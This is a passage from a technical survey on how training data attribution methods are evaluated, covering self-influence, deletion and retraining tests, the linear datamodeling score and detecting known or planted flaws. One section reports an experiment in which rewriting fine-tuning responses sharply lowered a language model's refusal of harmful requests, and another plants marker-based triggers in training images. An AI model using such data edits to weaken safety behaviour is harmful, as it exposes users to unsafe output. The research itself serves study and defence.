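Vitel and Chhabra call the measure a useful proxy, especially with voting, but say that correlations between 0.5 and 0.7 are "not consistently reliable across all configurations". With voting on Mistral, four of the five scores reached at least 0.8, while the gradient cosine reached only 0.4.

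Vitel and Chhabra ranked training examples by their effect on separate validation data. This is a form of test influence rather than self-influence, so their results don't validate the self-influence test. Some correlation is also unsurprising, because the measure counts planted errors and the filter improves the model partly by removing them.

A fairly high correlation between the noise detection rate and accuracy helps a developer choose among filters, but it doesn't guarantee that filtering is worthwhile. On Llama, the correlation was about 0.6 for several scores, yet no combination of layers and score did better than removing 30% of the data at random, even when the filter had removed a large share of the wrong labels.

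Filtering also differs from explaining a single prediction because a filter adds up each training example's effects over many validation examples, so the developer wants to find outliers that harm all of them. A method that returned the same list of training examples for every input could be an excellent filter without explaining any particular prediction.

### Running the same methods on several tests

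If success on the self-influence test carried over, methods should rank in roughly the same order on other tests. Several projects now allow this comparison, though their designs affect how much a change in ranking would mean.

Bareeva and colleagues include the self-influence test in their toolkit, along with the identical-class and identical-subclass tests, top-k cardinality and several others. They warn that results from separate papers are often not comparable, because each paper has its own assumptions and implementation details. They demonstrate the toolkit by comparing influence functions, last-layer TracIn, representer points, TRAK and random scores on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

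That demonstration uses two models. The self-influence test used a network trained on data with 30% of the labels wrong, which reached 43% accuracy. The identical-subclass test and top-k cardinality used a second network, trained without those errors, which reached 56%. If a method ranked first on one test and last on another, the cause could be the test or the model. A cleaner comparison would run all the tests on the network trained with wrong labels.

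Yolcu and colleagues also run several tests on the same methods, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that earlier methods perform inconsistently across tests, take too much computation, or both. But their test for wrong labels doesn't use self-influence. Earlier papers had used a different ranking rule for each method, so Yolcu and colleagues chose one rule for all methods. They add up the absolute values of each training example's scores over the whole test set and inspect the examples with the highest totals first.

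This rule can be applied to the gradient cosine, and it uses the scores between different examples, which the self-influence test ignores. But a mislabeled example with a long gradient gets a high total if it scores highly for every test input, behavior that Hanawa and colleagues identified as a failure. A method could therefore do well on this test because its explanations are unspecific.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) combines the self-influence test with two retraining tests. One retrains the model without the top-ranked training examples. The other, the linear datamodeling score, measures how well a method predicts the changes in a model's output when it trains on each of 50 random halves of the data. The paper also computes scores from networks with random parameters, and reports that on one task even these scores beat a random ranking.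 Some of a method's success can therefore come from the data and the network's design, without any training.

*DATE-LM* (2025), another recent work, is a benchmark for language models that doesn't rely on self-influence. Each method scores the training data against a set of reference examples, and the benchmark then selects a subset of the data by those scores and evaluates it on a task. Its leaderboard lets users rank methods separately for each task, so a method can be useful without being the best on every task.

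Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, go further and design their method not to reward label noise. It scores a group of training examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about a given input without them. They test how well it predicts the effects of changing the data, retrieves known sources and selects small training sets. A flipped label needn't reduce uncertainty about anything else, so a poor result on the self-influence test would be weak evidence that the method fails at its intended task.

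The comparison closest to a test of faithfulness comes from Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They call detecting mislabeled examples a "proxy task" and propose a more direct standard for developers who have only the finished model. They train two copies of that model a little further, one on all the data and one without a given example, and subtract one copy's output from the other's to remove the effect of the extra training itself. They average the results over several random data orders to reduce noise.

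Wei and colleagues compared eight attribution methods with this standard on tabular, image and text data. The simpler methods, including the gradient dot product and gradient cosine, sometimes matched it closely after a little further training, but matched it less well as training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never matched it as well as the simpler methods did at their best. This agrees with part of Hanawa and colleagues' ranking, which also put the gradient dot product above the influence function, but Wei and colleagues' comparison doesn't depend on class labels or on what users find convincing.

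They also found that the standard itself can detect mislabeled examples. A method that reproduced the standard perfectly would therefore detect them too, so a developer has some reason to doubt a method that can't. But detecting them doesn't show that a method reproduces the standard, because the gradient dot product and its one-sided cosine find the same wrong labels while giving different explanations for the same prediction.

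## Removing the named examples and retraining

If an explanation names the training examples behind a prediction, deleting those examples and retraining the model should change the prediction. The removal test checks whether this happens. Unlike the self-influence test, it uses a method's scores for new inputs.

### The protocol

1. Choose a prediction to explain and record the model's loss on it.
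2. Score every training example by its test influence on that loss.
3. Delete the m strongest proponents, retrain the model with the same settings and measure the loss again. It should have gone up.
4. Put the proponents back, delete the m strongest opponents and retrain. The loss should go down.
5. Delete m random examples and retrain, to see how much the loss changes when the choice of examples carries no information.
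6. Repeat all this for other predictions and average the changes.

The hypothetical method described earlier, with accurate self-scores and random scores everywhere else, would fail this test because it would name random examples. The removal test can also distinguish the gradient dot product from its one-sided cosine, which the self-influence test can't do.

### Deletions from a language model's training data

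Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FASTIF*, ran the version that Madsen and colleagues recommend in their survey. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, about 390,000 sentence pairs, to judge whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Their main aim was to find the most influential training pairs for a prediction faster. This took more than two hours per prediction with ordinary influence functions. They cut it to about a minute and a half on four graphics cards, partly by scoring only the training pairs whose features were closest to those of the explained pair.

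They then used the removal test to see whether the faster version had lost accuracy. They picked ten predictions, five right and five wrong, and deleted 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 training pairs at a time. For the random deletions, they drew pairs with each of the three labels.

On average, deleting proponents raised the loss and deleting opponents lowered it, and both versions of the method generally did better than random deletion. Deleting a single pair had little effect, but the effect grew with the number of pairs deleted. Even 100 pairs are less than 0.03% of the training set, so any visible change is fairly impressive. But each average covers only five predictions, too few to estimate how often the method fails on an individual prediction.

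They also found that only about 20% of the pairs with the most influence under the full calculation were among the 5,000 nearest neighbors of the explained pair. In its quickest setting, the fast version searched only the nearest 1,000, so it must have missed most of these pairs. Yet deleting the pairs it named changed the loss about as much as deleting those from the full calculation. Two different lists can evidently pass the removal test about equally well, so passing shows that the named examples matter, but not that they matter most.

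Han and colleagues deleted far more data, removing 10% of their 10,000 training examples for each explained prediction. They then retrained BERT and measured the change in its confidence in the original prediction. They did this for film reviews and for sentence pairs, and repeated it with five random starting points.

| Deleted 10% of the training data | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
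| Strongest proponents | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Strongest opponents | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| Examples with scores nearest zero | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Random examples | −1.67% | +0.13% |

Han and colleagues conclude that influence functions behave "reasonably and reliably" for BERT on both tasks. The proponents clearly mattered more than random examples. The evidence for opponents is weaker because, for film reviews, the 0.17% change is smaller than the 0.50% variation between starting points.

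Part of the effect of deleting the proponents may come from their labels. Suppose the 10,000 reviews are evenly split, and the 1,000 strongest proponents of a "positive" prediction are all labeled "positive". Deleting them leaves 4,000 positive reviews and 5,000 negative ones. A well-calibrated classifier would cut its odds of "positive" by a fifth for that reason alone, so a confidence of 0.80 would fall to 0.76. Random deletion doesn't cause this shift, because it removes both labels in about equal numbers. Any 1,000 positive reviews could therefore appear to explain the prediction. A fairer control would delete random examples with the same labels as the named ones. Guo and colleagues' deletions were too small to shift the balance of labels noticeably.

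The size of the deletion also matters because a developer might read the first five reviews on a list, and a test that deletes 1,000 provides very little evidence about those five.

### Training on the named examples instead

Guo and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, giving a model more training on the named examples instead of taking them away.

One version tested whether the examples help an observer predict what the model will do. The observer was a second model, called a simulator, trained on the same inputs with the first model's answers as labels. The simulator was then trained a little more on a single influential example, to check whether it became better at predicting the first model's answer to a new input. Over 20 inputs, influential examples generally changed the simulator's loss more than random ones did. Proponents of the first model's answer improved the simulator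 when that answer was right, and opponents of the correct label improved it when the answer was wrong, as expected, since those examples had pushed the first model toward its error.

This experiment is weaker evidence about explanations than it seems, because the simulator closely resembles the original model. It largely tests whether influence scores can predict the result of a training step, whereas a person who reads the same example learns from it differently.

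In the other version, Guo and colleagues tried to repair the model and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. They took ten HANS pairs from a validation set, found the MultiNLI training pairs that helped most on them, and trained the model for one step on ten of those. After ten rounds, average accuracy on HANS had risen by more than 5.8%, about 2.5% more than when they trained directly on the ten validation pairs. Training on harmful examples made the model worse.

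Helpful examples that the model had not been trained on produced similar gains. Accuracy rose by more than 5.9% with examples from the HANS training data, and by more than 2.7% with ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool existing models. On Amazon product reviews, helpful examples made little difference.

The repair works in practice, but it measures something different from the removal test. It shows what more training on an example would do now, which may differ from what the example did the first time. The difference is clearest for unseen examples, which can't have caused any of the model's earlier predictions.

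### Exact leave-one-out effects can do badly

In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found that leave-one-out effects did only marginally better than random choice on a removal test. Leave-one-out effects ought to do very well on such a test, because they come from actual deletions.

Brophy and colleagues studied models made of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Such models are popular for tabular data and quick to train, which makes large removal tests practical. For 100 predictions per dataset, they deleted between 0.1% and 2% of the training data and retrained. They used 22 datasets but ran the main comparison on 13 of the smaller ones because some methods were slow.

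To find out what had gone wrong, they deleted the top examples one at a time. Deleting the top example in the leave-one-out ranking raised the loss more than deleting the top example in any other ranking, as it should. But the loss dropped back after the second deletion, so on average, deleting the top two examples raised it less than deleting only the first.

Their explanation is that removing one example can change where a tree splits the data, which can change a prediction a lot. An example ranks high if its removal happens to cause such a change. But when the developer also removes another high-ranking example, the trees change again, and the second change can cancel the first.

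The result for LeafRefit supports this account. LeafRefit recalculates the trees' output values without a given example but keeps the splits fixed, so it is a less exact version of leave-one-out retraining. It ranked highest in the removal test. Recomputing the scores after every deletion helped all the methods, but leave-one-out still leveled off below LeafRefit and BoostIn, the researchers' adaptation of TracIn to trees.

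The leave-one-out effect, which influence functions were meant to estimate, is no longer the right quantity once a test deletes more than one example. The best method also depends on what the researcher does to the examples. When Brophy and colleagues changed the labels of the top examples instead of deleting them, LeafRefit stayed ahead, but BoostIn fell behind two methods based on how similarly the trees process two examples.

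### Faults in the test itself

**Removing one example may have little effect if a near-duplicate remains.** Suppose the courier firm from the earlier example has four parcels that traveled 1 km for €1 each, and two that traveled 4 km for €8 each. The best-fitting rate is €1.89 per km. Deleting one of the long trips lowers it only to €1.80, but deleting both lowers it to €1. For a new 4 km parcel with a fee of €8, deleting one long trip raises the squared error by 0.44, and deleting both raises it by 15.8.

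An explanation that names only one of the long trips would do poorly in a removal test, even though that trip is half of the cause. K and Søgaard illustrate the same problem with a classifier in which two neighboring points hold the decision boundary in place, and removing either one barely moves it. They consider it misleading to say that these points have no influence. The problem is probably common in web text, which contains many copies and paraphrases. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy in the training text lowers the performance of attribution methods for language models.

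**Random variation can exceed the effect of removing an example.** Two training runs on identical data usually give different models. Suppose the loss on a film review varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting one training review raises that loss by 0.01 on average. If a researcher trains one model with the training review and one without, the model trained without it will have the lower loss about 44% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half the effect would take 200 runs with the training review and 200 without it.

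K and Søgaard's leave-one-out effects were unstable enough to suggest that real cases can be this bad. On their MNIST digits, the correlation between the effects in models with different initial parameters was only 0.043. It was 0.112 when they changed the order of the training data and 0.147 when they changed the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. On their handwritten letters, none of the three correlations exceeded 0.014. Influence functions were no more stable, and their highest correlation was 0.071.

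**The examples that most affect the loss may not help explain the error.** Suppose the training data for the film-review model contain fifty scraps of web-page code, and deleting them changes the loss on the misclassified review more than any other deletion. A method that names the scraps passes the removal test and is right about the cause. But the developer still doesn't know why the model classified "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" as positive. Three reviews that use "handsome" approvingly might have a smaller effect and explain the error much better. The removal test measures faithfulness, but a developer also needs an explanation they can use.

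**Retraining takes a lot of compute.** With ten predictions, five deletion sizes and two directions, a test like that of Guo and colleagues requires 100 retrainings for each method, because each method selects different examples. The random controls require additional retrainings. The self-influence test needs only one trained model, which probably explains much of its popularity.

### Averaging over training runs

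Fixing everything random, so that the runs with and without the example start from the same parameters and see the data in the same order, may not make the scores stable. K and Søgaard kept the starting parameters the same when they deleted an example, and their scores still varied from one starting point to the next.

Even with a fixed random seed, deleting one example can shift later examples into different batches, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues pointed out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). Small differences then grow during training, and the two runs can end with very different parameters. *LoRIF* (2026) avoids the shift by deleting each example from its own batch, which shrinks from eight examples to seven, and leaving every other batch unchanged. To measure the effects of just 50 single deletions, its researchers trained 2,550 models, with one full run and 50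 reduced runs for each of 50 seeds.

K and Søgaard instead recommend averaging each score over models with different starting points and data orders, and they call the result expected influence. They averaged over 20 models, then over another 20, and compared the two sets of averages.

| Method | Digits, single models | Digits, averages of 20 | Letters, single models | Letters, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
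| Leave-one-out effect | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Influence function | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.011 |
| TracIn | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.710 | 0.944 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.759 | 0.960 | 0.532 | 0.865 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

These correlations compare the sizes of the scores, so a few examples with large effects can dominate them. That may be why the correlation for leave-one-out effects on the digits rose to 0.595 while the rank correlation, which gives every example equal weight, only reached 0.130. Averaging did not help influence functions, but for leave-one-out effects it seems to have revealed a few examples that really mattered and left the order of the rest close to random.

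Mlodozeniec and colleagues extend this idea by treating training as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models. They define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is missing, which can affect both the average output and how much the output varies between runs. In a small regression problem, removing the data point with the most influence on the distribution made the predictions much less certain but moved the average only modestly. Removing a different point moved the average most.

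They conclude that leave-one-out effects are "not broken, just noisy". They predicted the effect of deleting a single example by tracing how a change in its weight would spread through every training step. The predicted and actual outputs were almost uncorrelated for individual models, but correlated extremely well when both were averaged over many runs. This suggests that K and Søgaard's low figures came largely from too few runs, although it doesn't show how many runs their tasks would have needed.

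Averaging also helped in practice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that influence functions had marked as harmful, and retrained an image model without them. Test accuracy rose more on average when they chose the images by scores averaged over ten models than when they used only the scores of the model they were about to retrain, even though that model's scores came from the same seed as the retraining.

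But the average effect isn't always enough to decide which example to delete. Panda and colleagues describe two suspect training examples. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while deleting the second raises it by 1% one time in ten and otherwise does nothing. Both deletions have the same average effect. A developer who can retrain only once should probably delete the first, while one who plans to train many models and keep the best should delete the second.

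Averaging influence scores over 20 other models also shows what the training data tend to produce, whereas a developer usually wants to know why one particular model, perhaps one already in use, misread a review. If half of the 20 models read the review correctly, the average scores may poorly explain why the developer's model misread it. The average is more useful for cleaning or choosing data, because the developer is going to retrain anyway.

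### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers now commonly use a version of the removal test that deletes random parts of the training data instead of the named examples. Park and colleagues introduced this version, the linear datamodeling score, in *TRAK* (2023), which also proposed the attribution method of that name. The score builds on earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues, who predicted a model's output from the list of examples in its training set.

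To compute the linear datamodeling score, a researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, usually half of it each time, and trains models on each subset. For each explained input, the researcher averages the outputs of the models trained on the same subset. The attribution method predicts this average by summing its scores for the training examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over many explained inputs.

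Suppose a training set has four reviews, and a method scores their effect on how strongly the model favors "positive" for a new review as 4 (A), 3 (B), 1 (C) and −2 (D). The outputs below are invented.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Probability of "positive" after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.74 |
| B and C | 4 | 0.76 |
| A and D | 2 | 0.60 |

The method orders the subsets correctly except that it swaps the middle two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. A fully correct order would score 1, and random orders would average 0.

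This design avoids several of the faults above. Removing half of the data changes a model far more than removing one example does, so the effect is easier to distinguish from random variation. If a review appears twice, keeping one copy can mask the effect of removing the other, but about a quarter of the subsets contain neither copy. And since the subsets don't depend on any method's ranking, the same retrained models can be used to test every method on every explained input.

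Random variation between training runs remains a problem. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) divided the variance in a model's output between runs on the same training subset by the variance between subsets. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 3.43, so the seed affected the output for a typical image more than the choice of 25,000 training images did.

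Such variation lowers every method's score. If λ is this ratio and R is the number of runs per subset, the measured correlation is the true correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R). The last two columns below show the measured correlation this formula gives for a perfect method.

| Training data and model | Ratio λ | Highest expected correlation, 1 run per subset | Highest expected correlation, 5 runs per subset |
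|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text), GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| QNLI (question and sentence pairs), BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The ratios are medians over the explained inputs, so the limits are approximate. Still, a score of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 with one run per subset would be close to the limit, while the same score on QNLI would be well below it. Researchers can't compare scores from different datasets, or from papers that used different numbers of runs, without correcting for these limits.

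Vary and colleagues propose such a correction. They estimate the random variation from as few as two runs per subset and remove its contribution from the score. They needed between a fifth and a half as many retrainings to reproduce the usual score with five runs per subset. With a separate correction for the limited number of subsets, they matched the accuracy of 96 subsets with 32. They checked both corrections by training 40 models on each of 300 subsets of CIFAR-10, 12,000 in total.

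The score also assumes that the effects of training examples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with four groups of training data where they don't. The model succeeds if its training data include group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. The groups are equally important, so a fair method gives them equal scores. Removing groups 1 and 2 should then have the same effect as removing groups 1 and 3, but the first removal makes the model fail and the second changes nothing. Even the best possible list of scores, with one per group, can't predict the effect of every removal perfectly.

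The score is also less useful to a developer who reads only the top of a list, because it depends on sums over half of the training set. Unless a few examples dominate those sums, a method could put the wrong five examples first and still score almost as well.

### Results on language models in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers can't train a large language model hundreds of times, so most of these tests use small models or fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Researchers often fine-tune GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text. In *Bergson* (2026), a paper describing a software library for attribution, Quirke and colleagues retrained the model 400 times to check their versions of four methods on 50 test passages.

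With the same library's setup, Vary and colleagues averaged influence scores over ten models and got a linear datamodeling score of 0.464 for influence functions with EK-FAC, an approximation of the inverse Hessian that works for large models. Others had reported 0.468, so the result seems reproducible. With five runs per subset, random variation should lower a method's score on this task by only about 4%, so most of the gap between 0.464 and 1 comes from the method or from effects that aren't additive.

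Other methods have done much worse, even on smaller models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a score of 0.11 on Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. That was the best result from a wide search over the method's settings. A developer can't run such a search without doing the retraining that the method was meant to avoid.

Tests that delete the named examples are usually smaller. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrains a model from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, at most 0.6% of the training set, but does this for only four generated texts. The paper's main measure is the tail-patch score, which takes less compute. It is the change in the model's probability for the text after a little more training on the named examples. Like Guo and colleagues' reversed experiments,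 it is limited because it measures what the examples would do now.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging results for removal. They fine-tuned four language models with between one and seven billion parameters, and used influence functions to rank the training examples by how much they made the models more or less likely to decline to answer unanswerable questions. They then deleted 2.5% of the training data from one end of the ranking, or doubled its weight, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the strength of the weighting did not help. They cite two earlier studies, by Li and colleagues (2025) and Lee and colleagues (July 2026), in which influential examples also had little advantage over random ones.

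But when they kept the same examples and rewrote the responses, the models' behavior changed a lot. They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the largest of the four models. The table gives its scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher is better.

| Change to the training data | Examples changed | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.841 | 0.937 |
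| Deleted | Predicted to encourage refusal | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| Deleted | Predicted to discourage refusal | 0.825 | 0.932 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.806 | 0.921 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | Predicted to encourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.514 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | Predicted to discourage refusal | 0.584 | 0.657 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | Random | 0.631 | 0.677 |

Deleting the examples at the top of the ranking gave the same HarmBench score as deleting those at the bottom. On WildGuard, the model became slightly safer without the examples the method had identified as making it safe. Deleting random examples lowered both scores the most. Differences this small could easily be random variation, but that would still be a poor result for a method meant to find the responsible examples.

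One plausible reason is redundancy. If thousands of other examples also teach a model to refuse, or if it learned to refuse before fine-tuning, removing 2.5% of the fine-tuning data would have little effect on its refusals. The failure would resemble the courier firm's two long trips on a much larger scale. Removing many examples at once is also a far larger change than the tiny reweighting that influence functions assume.

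Rewriting the selected examples lowered both scores more than rewriting random ones, so the ranking does contain information. But this doesn't show that the original examples caused the refusals. Rewriting random examples produced about half of the largest drop on HarmBench and more than half on WildGuard. Much of the change therefore came from the new responses. Luo and colleagues warn against treating rewriting as a test of what influence functions predict, because a rewritten example teaches the model something the original didn't.

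## Finding a known flaw in the training data

The removal test shows whether the named examples mattered, but not which examples the method should have named. To know that in advance, researchers choose predictions caused by a known flaw in the training data, either one already found or one they planted. A method passes if its test influence scores for the prediction identify the flawed examples. The result is unreliable if the researchers are wrong about the cause.

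### The word-overlap shortcut

Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another often learn to look for shared words. This shortcut gets many pairs right in MultiNLI, where sentence pairs that share many words are especially likely to be labeled "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. HANS, the test set on which Guo and colleagues' repaired model improved, tests for this shortcut. In each of its pairs, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but only half of the pairs are entailments. For example, "the banker is in a tall building" doesn't imply "the banker is tall".

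McCoy and colleagues created HANS and used it to test four models that did well on MultiNLI. All four predicted "entailment" far too often, which suggests that they use the shortcut in general. Han and colleagues wanted to know whether a model had used it for a particular prediction.

Han and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs and, for each explained pair, plotted the influence score of every training pair against its word overlap. If the model uses the shortcut, overlap should be high at both ends of the influence ranking, because high-overlap pairs labeled "entailment" would be the strongest proponents of an "entailment" prediction and high-overlap pairs with the other label would be its strongest opponents. They therefore fitted a quadratic curve to each plot. The coefficient of the squared term is positive if overlap rises toward both ends, and about zero if overlap and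 influence are unrelated.

The table gives the average coefficients in thousandths. The last two rows use HANS entailments with the second sentence negated, so that it no longer follows from the first.

| Explained pairs | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted "entailment" | 3.28 | Not reported |
| HANS, predicted "non-entailment" | 3.30 | Not reported |
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 0.65 | Not reported |
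| HANS entailments, original | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| HANS entailments, negated | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the model detects the overlap in HANS pairs even when it doesn't predict "entailment", and that it depends on overlap much less for ordinary pairs. Negation words such as "not" are a competing shortcut because they often appear in examples with the other label. Adding a negation word made negation more influential and overlap less influential.

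Part of this has a simpler explanation. All HANS pairs have complete overlap, so a method that just favored training pairs resembling the explained one would also produce a high coefficient for HANS and a lower one for ordinary pairs. Negating a sentence also changes the overlap. When "the lawyers saw the professor" becomes "the lawyers did not see the professor", only four of its seven words still appear in the first sentence. Han and colleagues call the pattern a "necessary" but not "sufficient" condition for concluding that the model used the shortcut.

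### Which methods find it

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, used the same shortcut to compare methods. They applied each method to HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly classified as entailments, presumably because the two sentences shared words, and measured the average word overlap in the ten training pairs that the method ranked highest.

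| Score | Average overlap in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 |
| Representer points | 0.35 |
| Influence function | 0.44 |
| Relative influence | 0.56 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.44 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.56 |
| Dot product of the model's last-layer features | 0.44 |
| Cosine of the model's last-layer features | 0.56 |
| Cosine of features from a general-purpose sentence encoder | 0.39 |

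Dividing out the vectors' lengths accounts for most of the difference, raising the overlap from 0.44 to 0.56 for the influence function, the gradient dot product and the last-layer features alike. The self-influence test can't detect this improvement. Hanawa and colleagues also found that cosines did better, but their tests, unlike the known-flaw test, gave higher scores for agreement between classes.

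The feature cosine did as well as the best gradient scores and took less than a ten-thousandth of a second per prediction, while influence functions over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes. The general-purpose encoder is a useful control because it measures how similar two texts are without having learned the task. It did no better than random choice, so the feature cosine must have found the overlapping pairs through something BERT learned from MultiNLI.

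The influence function's poor result seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' findings. One likely reason is that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used only the last layer for this test. Another is that a curve fitted to 10,000 training pairs can show a slight tendency that is invisible in the top ten, which are probably all a developer would read. Someone who didn't already suspect word overlap might not notice even an overlap of 0.56.

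The same paper includes a removal test, in which the gradient dot product did better than the gradient cosine, the reverse of the earlier result. Deleting the 500 top-ranked MultiNLI pairs and retraining lowered the probability of the original prediction by an average of 0.446 when pairs were ranked by dot product and 0.279 when they were ranked by cosine. Random deletion lowered it by 0.029. Deletions this large may also shift the balance of labels. Both results can be right, because badly fitted examples with long gradients can have a large effect on a prediction without revealing the shortcut behind it.

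### Finding a flaw without knowing what to look for

In both studies, the researchers knew they were looking for word overlap. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) criticize this approach in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* and try to find flaws nobody has described. A model may not use every artifact in its training data, so they edit inputs to check whether each suspected artifact changes the predictions.

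Their method finds the training examples with the most influence on a prediction, then highlights the words in them that contribute most to that influence. One way to choose the words is to compute how the influence score would change if each word's numerical representation changed slightly. The developer can then read the highlighted examples or count which words are highlighted most often.

They first tried it on a known artifact. Some film reviews on the website IMDB contain a rating, such as "8/10", which gives away the label. When they changed the ratings in 100 test reviews to the opposite extreme, 38% of the predictions flipped, so the model was using them. They then checked how often a rating was among the top five words that each method returned:

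- Highlighting words in the test review itself found a rating for 78% of reviews.
- Counting all the words in the most influential training reviews, as ranked by relative influence, found one for 0%.
- Highlighting words in those same training reviews before counting found one for 98%.

The influential reviews evidently contained the clue, but common words hid it.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues next examined a set of tweets labeled as hateful, offensive or neither, in which earlier work had found bias against African American English. They read the training tweets that most influenced the predictions for misclassified tweets, but could not identify the problem. The combined method returned "!", "@", "you", "is", "white" and "trash". Hiding "white" flipped the prediction for a third of the tweets that contained it. The rate was 13.6% for "you" and 7.6% for "!", compared with 1.8% for a random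 word.

Reading the examples did work in another case, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training questions often had the same form. The researchers changed these questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should have reversed every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed. They had found a real weakness without looking for it, though it isn't a dataset artifact, because the form isn't associated with a particular answer.

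They also ran a small user study with nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. They planted three shortcuts in film reviews, using neutral adjectives, first names and pronouns that appeared mainly or only with one label. Each student tried to identify the shortcuts from ten misclassified reviews at a time, using a different kind of explanation for each shortcut. The students could also enter their own reviews to see how the model responded.

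| Explanation | Shortcuts identified | Average number of reviews tried |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples (relative influence) | 3.7% | 6.4 |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 |
| Influential training examples with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 |

Most students gave up early when they had only training examples. Nine people are too few for precise estimates, and the students didn't all see the same combinations of shortcut and explanation. But the gap between 3.7% and 47.0% is large, and relative influence is one of the better methods in the overlap test. A list of training examples can therefore contain measurable evidence of a flaw that a reader still can't see.

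The combined method also needs test inputs on which the flaw causes errors. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this requirement the method's biggest limitation, because such inputs are hard to collect when nobody knows what the flaw is.

### Planted causes

Researchers can be much surer of what caused a model's error when they plant the flaw themselves. They add a marker, such as a small colored square, to some training images and change the labels of those images to another class. The trained model then assigns that class to any new image with the marker. The explanation method should identify the marked training images as the cause.

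K and Søgaard propose testing whether a method can find a known flaw in the training data, instead of using leave-one-out effects and class tests. In a set of 1,000 handwritten digits, they marked 100 zeros and relabeled them as ones. They did the same with the letters A and B from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. For each method, they averaged the scores over 20 models and compared the scores of the marked training images with those of the clean images in each class.

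On the digits, the marked images had the highest average scores under every method. On the letters, only the two versions of TracIn and the gradient cosine succeeded. Influence functions, representer points and the gradient dot product failed, although the models were small and the marker was the same in every image.

Representer points failed on the letters, even though their scores for clean letters had been very stable. Two separate averages of those scores, each over 20 models, had a correlation of 0.943.

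In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set a much harder task by marking only 20 of about 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Influence functions placed two of the 20 among the 190 highest-scoring images. A random ranking would place an average of 0.08 marked images there, so the scores contain some information, but a developer who checked all 190 would miss 18 of the marked images.

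Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would fail this test. Lin and colleagues retrained the model without individual images and found that many marked images had leave-one-out effects almost as small as those of clean ones. When one marked image is missing, the model still learns what the marker means from the other 19. In a version with 50 marked images, deleting up to half of the training data at random had no visible effect on the planted prediction. The test assumes that an explanation should include every member of a group that jointly caused the prediction, which is what a developer cleaning up the data would want.

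Their own method trains many models on random subsets of different sizes and estimates each image's average effect across those models. In small subsets, a single marked image can change the prediction. A regression then selects the few images with clear effects. With 20 marked images, 95.3% of the images it selected were marked, and it found 58.8% of the marked ones. This took about 2,500 training runs, but the same models can be used to explain other predictions.

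### Controls for planted flaws

Planted flaws are usually cruder than natural ones. A colored square looks the same in every image and always goes with the wrong label, while sentence pairs overlap to different degrees and most of their labels are correct. Bejan and colleagues found a similar gap between shuffled labels and real mistakes. Marking fewer examples makes the task harder, but the best safeguard is to edit inputs to confirm that the model uses a natural flaw, then test on that flaw as well.

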